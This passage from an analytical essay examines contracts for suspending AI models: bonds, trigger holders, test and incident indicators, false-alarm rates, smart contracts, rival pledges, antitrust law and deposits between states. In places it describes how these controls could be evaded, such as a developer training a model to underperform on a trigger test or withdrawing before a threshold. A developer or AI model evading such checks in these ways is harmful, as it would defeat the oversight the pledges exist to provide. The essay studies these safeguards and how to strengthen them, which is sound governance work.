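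The holder could post its own bond and lose it if an arbitrator found that it had acted in bad faith. Suppose a holder could make $50 million by betting against the developer's shares before a needless halt, and an arbitrator would find bad faith in 40% of such cases. The bond would have to be at least $125 million to deter this. If tying up the money costs 8% a year, the holder would need another $10 million a year in fees. A bank or insurer could post a bond that large, but a nonprofit evaluator probably could not, so the parties might ask an insurer to post the bond and vet the holder.

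Courts already use a similar device. A party seeking a preliminary injunction in an American federal court must normally provide security to compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrong. The federal government is exempt, so a developer would not have that protection if a federal agency sought the injunction.

A bond that the holder would forfeit for an honest mistake raises A and brings back the hesitation, so the bond should cover only bad faith, such as secret trading or a false certificate. Honest mistakes are better corrected quickly than punished. The contract could require the holder to publish its reasons within 24 hours and let an arbitrator review the halt within five days, while the model stays off. This follows the order of events in the AI Kill Switch Act, except that someone other than the holder would review the halt.

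After a halt, the developer should be able to restart on day 91 unless the Tester has reported a new trigger event, and the holder should have to hand over the necessary keys or signatures by then. If the holder refuses, a deputy chosen at the start could supply them. The developer will also want the right to replace a bad holder, but it should not be able to do so during a halt. The other parties should have to agree to any replacement, since a developer that expected a trigger event would otherwise have reason to look for a more lenient holder.

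## Contract triggers that work without anyone's decision

An automatic trigger removes the trigger holder's hesitation, because the parties settle in advance how much evidence is enough. But the outcome then depends on the indicator they choose. No one can directly measure whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, so the contract has to use a proxy, such as a test score. The score can cross the contract's threshold even if the model is harmless, or stay below it even if the model is dangerous.

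### The parts of a trigger

The contract has to settle five things:

1. The indicator is the fact that someone measures, such as the model's score on a named biology test.
2. The source is whoever publishes the measurement. In the sample pledge this could be the Tester.
3. The threshold is the value that sets off the trigger, such as a score of 50%.
4. The waiting period is the time the reading must stay above the threshold, or the time between the crossing and the consequence.
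5. The consequence is what happens next. For example, the cloud host cuts off the listed servers for 90 days, or a bank pays out part of the bond.

The contract also has to say what happens if the source publishes nothing. If silence has no effect, the developer can avoid a halt by denying the Tester access, but if silence counts as a crossing, a software fault at the Tester could cost the invented developer $60 million a day. A reasonable compromise is to allow a few days' grace and name a second source. Many older loan contracts had no workable substitute for LIBOR, an interest rate whose main dollar versions ended in June 2023, so Congress had to pass a law supplying one.

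### What to measure

A test score is the indicator closest to the trigger event, but it depends partly on luck. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model would score 45% on an endless supply of similar questions. It would still reach 50% about 18% of the time on a 100-question test, and less than 0.1% of the time on a 1,000-question test. Extra questions don't help if the test measures the wrong skill, and a developer could train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the test.

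A count of incidents measures harm in the world, which is harder for a developer to fake, but it rises with the number of users. If a model normally causes four serious incidents a month and the threshold is ten a month, random variation alone will reach the threshold in about 9% of years. If usage grows by half, the average rises to six and chance alone will reach the threshold in about 65% of years, although the model is no more dangerous per user. The contract should therefore count incidents per million requests. It should also specify who decides what counts as a serious incident, since a developer that reports carefully will look worse than one that doesn't.

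A finding by a public body is easy to verify because it is a dated official document. The host no longer needs to make its own decision, but officials still have to make one, so the hesitation moves to the agency.

A competitor's halt can serve as a trigger because it is public and free to observe. It may also be the earliest warning of a flaw that both companies' models share. But the competitor may have stopped for commercial reasons, and a small company could switch off a model it hardly needs in order to force a suspension on a rival earning $60 million a day.

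| Indicator | Speed | Likely cause of a false alarm | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Days to weeks after testing begins | Luck, or a badly chosen test | The developer, through training |
| Incident rate | Only after harm has begun | A change in reporting habits | The developer, users and rivals |
| Public body's finding | Hours to years | Political pressure or a mistaken inquiry | Officials, and those who lobby them |
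| Competitor's halt | Within hours of the halt | A commercial or technical shutdown | The competitor |

### How often a trigger fires by mistake

If a daily check wrongly crosses its threshold on 0.1% of days, the trigger fires wrongly in about 31% of years (1 − 0.999^365). If each of those years brings a needless 90-day halt, the hypothetical developer expects to lose about $1.65 billion a year to false triggers, about six times the $270 million it expects to lose to genuine ones.

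Most alarms would also be false. If the trigger event happens in 5% of years and the check detects it 90% of the time, a genuine alarm occurs in 4.5% of years and a false one in 31%, so about one alarm in eight is genuine. The parties would probably cancel the arrangement after the first or second false alarm.

Requiring two of three indicators to cross their thresholds on the same day helps a great deal if their errors are independent. If each indicator errs with probability p, the probability that at least two err together is:

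3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 0.001, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.000003 a day, or 0.1% a year, and the expected cost of false alarms falls to about $6 million a year. If each indicator detects a real event 90% of the time, the chance that at least two of the three detect it is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97%, so detection improves too. A single faulty indicator can no longer set off the trigger or block it.

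The indicators' errors, like those of panel members, are rarely independent. Three biology tests may draw on the same published questions, and three incident counts may rely on the same news reports. The table shows the effect if some share of each indicator's errors occurs in all three at once. Each indicator still errs on 0.1% of days and misses 10% of real events.

| Share of errors common to all three | Years with a false alarm | Real events detected | Expected cost of false alarms per year |
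|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 97% | $6 million |
| One in ten | 3.7% | 97% | $200 million |
| Half | 17% | 94% | $900 million |
| All | 31% | 90% | $1.65 billion |

Even if only one error in ten is shared, false alarms become more than 30 times as frequent. Detection hardly changes, because with a 10% miss rate, independent misses already coincided quite often.

The parties can reduce shared errors by choosing different kinds of indicators, but those indicators may not respond to the same event. A model that could help make a biological weapon will produce no incidents until somebody uses it that way. Suppose the test score detects 90% of trigger events, an agency's finding detects 60% and the incident rate detects 30%. A trigger that requires any two of the three would detect only 67%, fewer than the test alone.

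Another option is for a crossing to halt the model for only 24 hours at first, while a second laboratory repeats the test. With the single daily check, the developer would have a false alarm about once every three years and lose $60 million each time. If the second laboratory wrongly confirms one false alarm in twenty, a needless 90-day halt follows in about 1.8% of years. The total expected cost is about $120 million a year instead of $1.65 billion. However, if the second laboratory misses one real event in ten, detection falls from 90% to 81%.

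### Triggers that fire late

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how negotiation can make a trigger slow. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the bank wanted money that would reach poor countries early in an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds whose buyers would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met the conditions in a 386-page prospectus. It also arranged $105 million of similar cover with reinsurers (Alloway 2020, *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*).

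For COVID-19, the conditions included at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in the countries the World Bank lends to, and 20 deaths in each of at least two countries. Twelve weeks also had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be growing exponentially. AIR Worldwide, an independent company, calculated whether the conditions were met. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. AIR needed data from that week and the next, so its report came out on 16 April, more than five weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic.

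Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m* explains that an earlier calculation had found the outbreak was not yet growing exponentially. When the bonds and swaps were later triggered, investors automatically lost the full $195.84 million available for a coronavirus, but the bank's steering body still had to divide the money among 64 poor countries. It did so on 27 April, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

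Artemis, a trade publication for this market, defends the timing. The poorest countries had reported only about 4,650 cases, less than 1% of the world total, when the outbreak met the last condition. That figure probably understates the virus's spread in countries that could do little testing. A trigger that depends on confirmed cases will fire later in countries with fewer laboratories.

The bonds never paid for Ebola. An outbreak that began in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the contract required 20 deaths in each of two countries. The facility's separate cash fund, which a committee controlled, paid $61.4 million towards that outbreak and an earlier one. In this case people with discretion released money when the formula didn't trigger a payment. But the committee's voting members were Australia, Germany and Japan, which had donated the money and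 lost nothing more by spending it.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. Investors would lose their principal in a payout, so they wanted a trigger that was unlikely to be met and high interest. A pledging developer is in the investors' position, because it loses $5.4 billion when the trigger is met. It will probably ask for a high threshold, several conditions and a long waiting period, and can defend each one as a protection against false alarms. A 12-week wait would be worth $5 billion to the invented developer, almost the full cost of the 90-day halt.

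### When the parties dispute whether the trigger fired

Banks issue AT1 bonds so that investors absorb losses in a crisis. Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had both a numerical trigger and one written in words. The bank would write the bonds off if its capital fell below a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets, 7% at most. It would also write them off after a "viability event", which broadly meant that the regulator considered a write-off necessary to save the bank, or that the bank needed public support to improve its capital.

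Credit Suisse's customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022, but the bank's main capital ratio was about 14% at the end of that year. The ratio measured the bank's ability to absorb losses, so it did not reflect the immediate danger that the bank would run out of cash. On 19 March 2023, as the government arranged a takeover by UBS, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off the bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs.

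About 3,000 bondholders and others appealed, and on 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked the order. It held that no viability event had occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements and the public support had only supplied cash (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). It also found that neither Swiss banking law nor the government's emergency ordinance gave FINMA a sufficient legal basis for the order.

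US arbitrators have disagreed about almost the same words. Credit Suisse had paid some bankers with certificates modelled on the AT1 bonds. According to Bloomberg's *UBS Defeats Ex-Credit Suisse Managing Directors’ Back-Pay Claims*, one arbitrator read "capital adequacy" broadly and accepted that the support counted as help with it, while another reached the opposite conclusion and awarded a banker nearly $1 million.

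FINMA and UBS appealed to Switzerland's highest court, which suspended the effect of the 2025 ruling. The bonds therefore stay worthless until the court decides (Mondaq, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026 (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*).

A suspension pledge that used a phrase such as "loss of control" could lead to a similar dispute, and the 90 days would be over long before a court settled it. The rule that applies until then therefore matters more than the final judgment. The sample pledge avoids most of this problem because its trigger is the Tester's written report and the model can stay off while an arbitrator reviews the halt.

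#### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI spent years changing a contract trigger that they found hard to define. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received a licence that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI controlled a trigger that it could gain from.

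In December 2024 the press reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit would be easier to check than general intelligence, but it could arrive years after the capability, and it depends on prices and costs as well as on the technology.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on such a declaration by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models made after AGI. An amendment in April 2026 reduced its effect further by having OpenAI pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI's technology made.

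Successive versions of the clause replaced a board's judgement with a panel's, and then largely with dates. Two companies can settle on dates because the clause only divides money and rights between them. A suspension pledge can't use dates in the same way because it has to respond to danger. Renegotiation is another risk for a pledge, since these companies could weaken their trigger whenever both found it inconvenient.

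### Triggers with little behind them

A trigger can also fire on time and have almost no effect. Companies that issue sustainability-linked bonds promise investors that they will meet an environmental or social target, usually by a set date. If they miss it, they must pay a higher interest rate on most of these bonds for the rest of the bond's life. Investors don't have to sue to get the higher rate, but the issuer helps choose the target, the date and the penalty.

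Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined 208 sustainability-linked bonds issued up to the end of 2021. On average, target dates fell about 57% of the way through the bond's life for bonds with an interest penalty, and about 36% for bonds that rewarded success with a lower rate. Issuers gain from a late date if they expect to pay a penalty and from an early one if they expect a reward. Bonds with larger penalties also tended to have later target dates.

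Their review of earlier research cites a comparison of 102 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuers. On average, the issuers borrowed at a rate 0.292 percentage points lower, and the penalty for missing a target was 0.266 points. As a rough estimate from these averages, the issuer of a ten-year, €1 billion bond would save about €29 million in interest. If it missed a target due 57% of the way through the term, it would pay about €11 million in penalties and still be about €18 million ahead. Results varied a good deal, and only 65% of the issuers borrowed more cheaply at all.

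Some bonds also let the issuer repay early, after a missed target but before the higher rate applies, according to *Sustainability Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Investors generally take a poor view of issuers that do this. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that such options tended to fall close to the target date, and that issuers with weak credit ratings favoured them.

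Companies have had to pay more interest under these triggers. The Greek utility Public Power Corporation missed its 2022 target on €775 million of notes, which added about €4 million a year to its interest bill, according to S&P Global (2023). IPE reported that the Italian energy company Enel later missed an emissions target and had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points on ten bonds. Those bonds made up about a third of Enel's €29.5 billion of such debt, so the penalty is roughly €25 million a year. Experts quoted in Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition* argue that such payments strengthen the market's credibility. The payments show that the clauses work as written, but are probably too small to change how a large utility generates power.

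An AI developer could make the same kind of promise to its lenders. If the invented developer had $10 billion of debt and its interest rate rose by 0.25 percentage points after a breach, it would pay an extra $25 million a year, which it earns from its model in ten hours. A right to withdraw the bond at short notice would be the equivalent of early repayment. If the threshold is 50% and the model's score rises from 35% to 46%, the developer could withdraw before the next test. A contract can prevent this by suspending the rights to withdraw and to change the terms once the score passes a lower line, such as 40%.

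### Triggers that cause panic

People who see a trigger approaching may act in ways that set it off. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies in one day would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

The market fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell through both again within half an hour of opening, reaching the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

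Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it begins and push the price towards the threshold. It's unclear how large this effect was in China, because investors were already worried about the economy, a falling currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the two thresholds were so close together that the market had little room to recover after the first halt. American exchanges pause trading at falls of 7% and 13%, and close at 20%. In March 2020 they paused four times at 7% and never reached 13%.

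A public indicator for an AI model could have a similar effect. As the score approached the threshold, customers and the developer's researchers might rush through months of work. The most dangerous model would then get its heaviest use just before its suspension. Limiting each customer to normal usage once the score passed a lower line would help. The Tester could also publish results only when they cross the threshold, though outsiders would then find it harder to check that the trigger was working.

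If people use a model more because they fear a halt, the extra requests could lead to more incidents and set off an indicator based on a raw incident count, even if the model had not changed.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital tokens and transfer them when its coded conditions are met. For the invented pledge, it might work as follows:

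1. The developer deposits tokens worth $9 billion.
2. Three named reporters each have a signing key.
3. If two of them sign a message that the model ran on a given day of the halt, the program sends $100 million to the recipient.
4. After 90 days of compliance, the program returns the rest to the developer.

The main gain is that no bank or escrow agent can hesitate over a payment. With payment certain, the smaller bond of $6.75 billion would be enough, saving the developer about $180 million a year in the cost of tying up money. But the 80% chance of proving a breach would stay the same, because the program cannot detect whether a model is running and acts only on what the reporters sign.

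Programmers call a source that reports outside facts to a contract an oracle, and relying on one raises the same problems as relying on a human trigger holder. In October 2022 a trader drove up the price of a thinly traded token on the exchange Mango Markets and borrowed about $110 million against his holdings. The lending program worked as written, but it valued those holdings at the inflated price.

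Reports about events in the wider world are even easier to dispute. Polymarket, a betting site, settles its bets with smart contracts and refers disputed results to a vote by holders of a token called UMA. In March 2025, a vote settled a market of about $7 million as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. One holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. A pledge worth $9 billion would give someone a much stronger motive to buy votes or bribe reporters.

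A smart contract can also often be changed. Many include an administrator's key so that programmers can repair mistakes, and whoever holds it can rewrite the terms. Without such a key, a flaw in the code could lose the whole deposit. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw to drain tokens worth more than $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money.

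As with a letter of credit, the developer could still sue to recover a forfeit that counts as a penalty. If the deposit were in tokens that track the dollar, their issuer could usually freeze them, perhaps on a court's order. If it were in a cryptocurrency such as ether, a fall in price would reduce the bond's value.

A smart contract can't switch off a model by itself. It could record that a permission had expired, but the developer's servers would still have to check the record. It also couldn't simply hold the key that unlocks the weights, because anyone can read data stored on a public blockchain.

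AI agents may have more use for automatic contracts than their developers do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes devices that enforce commitments in its list of systems that agents will need to deal with one another, and expects these devices to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. An agent that buys computing time from another agent can often confirm delivery in software. But checking a pledge to keep a model switched off for 90 days takes evidence from data centres and staff, so a letter of credit that pays on the Monitor's signed certificate would give the developer most of the speed of an automatic contract with fewer new risks.

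## Mutual pledges between rival companies and between states

A developer that halts alone loses customers to rivals that keep running. If its rivals pledge to halt at the same time, each company loses less by keeping its word, but a company that secretly breaks the pact can take customers from all the others. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which each participant does better by acting selfishly, although all would do better by cooperating.

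### Two rivals and one forfeit

Suppose two rival companies, both smaller than the developer in the earlier examples, sell similar models that share a dangerous flaw. The table shows what each would earn over a 90-day halt, in billions of dollars. Each figure is sales, including those of other products, minus the expected cost of a disaster, which would bring lawsuits and a government crackdown on both companies.

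| | Rival halts | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Company halts | 4 each | Company 1, rival 6 |
| Company runs | Company 6, rival 1 | 2 each |

If the rival halts, the company earns 6 by running and 4 by halting. If the rival runs, the company earns 2 by running and 1 by halting. Without a forfeit, both therefore run and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both halted.

A firm gains $2 billion more by running than by halting if its rival has halted, and $1 billion more if its rival is running. An expected forfeit of $2 billion therefore makes halting at least as good as running, whatever the rival does. This is the single-firm condition with the larger gain as g. If the bond pays out for only 60% of breaches, the contract has to set the forfeit at about $3.3 billion.

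A forfeit that is slightly too small can stop only one of the two companies. With an expected forfeit of $1.5 billion, a company earns $4.5 billion by running against a halted rival, more than the $4 billion it would get by halting too. But it earns only $0.5 billion by running against a rival that is also running, less than the $1 billion it would get by halting. Each company then wants to run only if the other halts, so the bolder one would probably run and the more cautious one would halt.

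A government could instead pay the companies to halt. To make halting the better choice in every case, it would have to pay each company $2 billion when both complied, or $4 billion in total. A forfeit costs the companies only the return on the deposited money, unless somebody breaks the pact or an inspector makes a mistake.

### Paying the rival or paying an outsider

Suppose the parties set the expected forfeit at $2.5 billion to leave a margin. They could pay forfeits to each other or to an outsider such as a public fund.

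| Outcome | Forfeits go to the rival | Forfeits go to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 4 each | 4 each |
| One runs | Runner 3.5, halter 3.5 | Runner 3.5, halter 1 |
| Both run | 2 each | −0.5 each |

Each company does better by halting under either rule, because a company that keeps running loses 2.5 no matter who receives the money. Paying the money to the rival also compensates a company that halts alone, which should make the pact easier to sign.

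But if both companies run, the payments to each other cancel and abandoning the pact together costs them nothing. This hardly matters while both would rather halt together. Suppose they then learn that a disaster would hurt the public much more than it would hurt them, so that each would earn 5 if both ran. With payments to each other, they would gain $1 billion each by giving up the pact. With payments to an outsider, they would be left with 2.5 each, so they would do better to keep halting. (That forfeit would still not hold a company that expected its rival to run, because halting alone would earn it only 1. The expected forfeit would have to be $4 billion.)

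Rivals can also abandon a pact without saying so, since neither will claim the other's forfeit if it has breaches of its own to hide. Cartels have faced a similar difficulty. The International Steel Cartel, which European producers formed in 1926, charged members for each ton they made above quota and paid the money into a common fund. German producers often exceeded their quota and owed most of the fines, and they soon bargained for lower ones.

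An outsider has no reason to keep quiet about a breach, but it may gain from alleging breaches that did not happen. If the chance of payment is 60%, each contract has to name a sum of about $4.2 billion for the expected forfeit to reach $2.5 billion. An outsider that receives the money from both companies would gain an expected $83 million from every percentage point it added to the chance of a wrongful finding. Rivals are also tempted to accuse each other falsely, but if both are equally exposed, their losses from mistakes should roughly cancel over time.

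The companies could split the money between the outsider and compensation for the company that kept its pledge. In the example where both would earn 5 by running, a joint breach gains each of them $1 billion, so at least $1 billion of the $2.5 billion, or 40%, has to go to the outsider.

### Sharing earnings instead of proving a breach

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied a way to sustain cooperation without punishing anyone. Before the game starts, the players commit to hand fixed shares of their future rewards to one another, which gives each a stake in the others' success. The researchers looked for the smallest transfers that make cooperation each player's best choice whatever the others do. They call the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep under this condition the self-interest level.

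In the two-company example, let t be the share of its earnings that each company gives the other. Against a halted rival, the company ends up with 4 if it halts and with 6(1 − t) + t, or 6 − 5t, if it runs. Halting is at least as good when:

4 ≥ 6 − 5t, which means t ≥ 0.4

If the rival keeps running, halting yields 1 + 5t and running yields 2, so the transferred share t must be at least 0.2 for halting to be at least as good. A transfer of 40% is enough whether the rival runs or halts, which puts the self-interest level at 60%.

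Nobody has to prove a breach under this arrangement, because auditors only have to measure earnings, as they already do. But secret research with a halted model may not show up in earnings for years, and a company that expects to outgrow its rival will not want to give away 40% of the proceeds.

Willis and colleagues also found that adding players can make cooperation much harder, depending on who affects whom. In the example, a company that runs alone gains $2 billion and costs its rival $3 billion. Suppose there are n companies, the $3 billion of harm falls equally on all the others, and each company divides what it gives away equally among them. For cooperation to hold, each company can keep at most 3/(2n + 1) of its earnings, which is 60% with two companies, 27% with five and 14% with ten.

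If each company could harm only one rival, the limit would stay at 60% for any number of companies, as long as each gave its 40% to the company that could harm it. A disaster caused by AI would probably hurt the whole industry, so the less favourable case is more realistic. Competition authorities would be unlikely to let five competitors each keep only 27% of their own earnings, because the arrangement would be close to a merger.

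### Pledges that wait for others to join

A company may refuse to sign a pledge to halt because it fears being the only one to do so. A conditional pledge removes that risk by binding the company only once enough others have signed. In the two-company example, a company that signs a conditional pledge still earns 2 if its rival refuses, the same as with no pledge, and earns 4 if the rival signs and both keep their pledges.

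Many treaties take effect only after enough states, or certain named states, have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 parties that produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states. It has never taken effect because several of those states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Requiring every important participant to join protects the others from being bound while a rival is not, but it also lets any one of them block the agreement.

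A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies mutual pledges to employees. Each signer would promise to stop work on making AI models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading developer also signed. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading developers. Signers could take leave, walk out or insist on doing only safety work.

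The organisers would first survey researchers to find out what version of the pledge they would accept. They would then build a website that checked each signer's employment and kept the names secret until the condition was met. The website would publish a running count of signers at each company without naming it, so signers could see when a walkout was near.

Requiring every company to reach N makes the pledge safer to sign but harder to trigger. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80% chance of reaching it, all seven would do so only 21% of the time. Requiring only five would raise that to 85%, but up to two companies could then keep working while their competitors' researchers were away.

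Signers could also lose their jobs, and foreign employees on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might attract government attention. According to the proposal, there is probably no way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer finds out. One reader added that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, which would make a walkout less effective.

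The proposal requires no deposit and lets signers withdraw if their circumstances change. Signers could see the running count approach N, the number at which the pledge takes effect, and those who only wanted to express concern would then have a reason to leave. A fixed notice period for withdrawal, say 60 days, would make the count more reliable.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust law as an obstacle to their plan for coordinated pausing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually hold agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output illegal without considering their benefits, but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements.

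The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output or innovation. A mutual suspension pledge fits that description even better, because it takes a product away from paying customers. Forfeits that rivals pay each other would also resemble the steel cartel's fines.

Safety is a weak antitrust defence if the argument is that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government case accusing them of agreeing to delay pollution controls. AI developers could reply that their agreement would delay a danger rather than a remedy, but they would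 have to persuade a court.

Companies have more freedom under antitrust law when they do not agree to limit their products. Each may halt its own model, and together they may ask the government for rules and share some technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covered information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, and does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

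The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research protection that Holland & Knight describe as only partial. The Act mainly requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits and limits damages to actual rather than triple for ventures that notify the government. Congress did not write it for agreements to stop selling a product.

#### The lawsuit over the September statements

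Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026 (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent paying users across the country, and claim that the companies made their subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down.

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs allege the coordination took place largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said competitive pressure was too strong for one company to slow down alone.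 The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for an exemption.

The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies made an agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, which are vague about pace. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to slow down, but his specific promise concerned outside evaluators. If the companies had signed a mutual pledge with a bond, the contract itself would prove the agreement.

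The case was still at an early stage in November. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and take its dispute to private arbitration. The judge then refused to separate the company from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

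#### The waiver that Amodei asked for

Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between the companies, or at least allowed them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Read literally, that waiver would protect talks about a halt but perhaps not a contract to carry one out. AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

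Officials were sceptical. Mondaq quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

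The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures offer different degrees of protection. But an agreement to switch off competing products is one of the hardest cases of joint safety work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows contributors still debating in November whether an agreed slowdown would need special protection.

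The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. A favourable letter would make a government case unlikely, but it would not stop subscribers from suing. Congress could block those suits by passing an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that rival suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. It is unclear whether a president would use it to halt AI models.

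Without a statute, it is safer for each developer to make a separate pledge to a customer or public agency and decide independently whether to sign. Making one company's pledge conditional on another's would bring back the antitrust risk, because the condition could look like an offer that the rival accepts by signing. Employees may have more protection, since American law exempts much collective action by workers from antitrust law. But the exemption less clearly covers a walkout over what a company builds than one over pay or conditions.

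### Deposits between states

Antitrust law does not prevent governments from making pledges to each other, but no court can reliably force a powerful state to pay for a breach. Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow for a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The United States would place money, other assets or computing resources with a third party and would recover them only if it kept the promise.

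Proponents of deposits see an advantage over relying on reputation. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little influence over a state that AI has made dominant. Forfeiting a deposit would impose a material loss in either case.

As with a company's bond, a fixed return date would let a state wait until it got its assets back and then break its promise. Returning the assets when the state reaches a certain level of AI has the same weakness, because the state would get them back just as it became most able to do harm. Patell and Guest suggest returning them only long after the state reaches that level. If it reached the level in 2030 and got its assets back in 2035, its rivals would have five years to negotiate or improve their own AI. The delay would not make the promise permanent, but it might prevent a war during those years.

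The size of the deposit is even harder to settle, because the power-shift problem also applies to states. A $300 billion deposit would be about 1% of America's annual output today, but only 0.1% if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, but a state that had become much stronger might refuse to add to it.

Even a modest deposit may help if the rival is unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether Americans would abuse it. The deposit then only has to make the rival confident enough not to start a war. But it would take an enormous deposit to reassure a rival that was sure it faced an aggressive and unstoppable opponent.

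A state that has grown powerful enough to overwhelm a rival might also be able to take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest, as a partial answer, that the holder destroy the assets as soon as it sees an attack, so the state would have to strike the rival and the holder at the same time. The holder therefore needs early warning and must be willing to act against a much stronger country.

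*AI Breakout Time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, suggests gaining that warning by setting the limit on AI well below the dangerous level. A state that crossed the limit would still need a long time to reach that level, so others could catch it first. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An early limit would also help with escrow, because the holder could act before the depositor became strong enough to take the assets back. But states would have to stop before their AI became dangerous, which gives them more to lose and a less obvious reason to agree.

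Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to them today, and they do not claim that it should.

### Chips under another state's control

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is the chip collateral mentioned earlier, which a host country could seize or destroy after a breach. Because the depositor can still use the chips remotely, it can leave them there indefinitely, with no need to set a return date.

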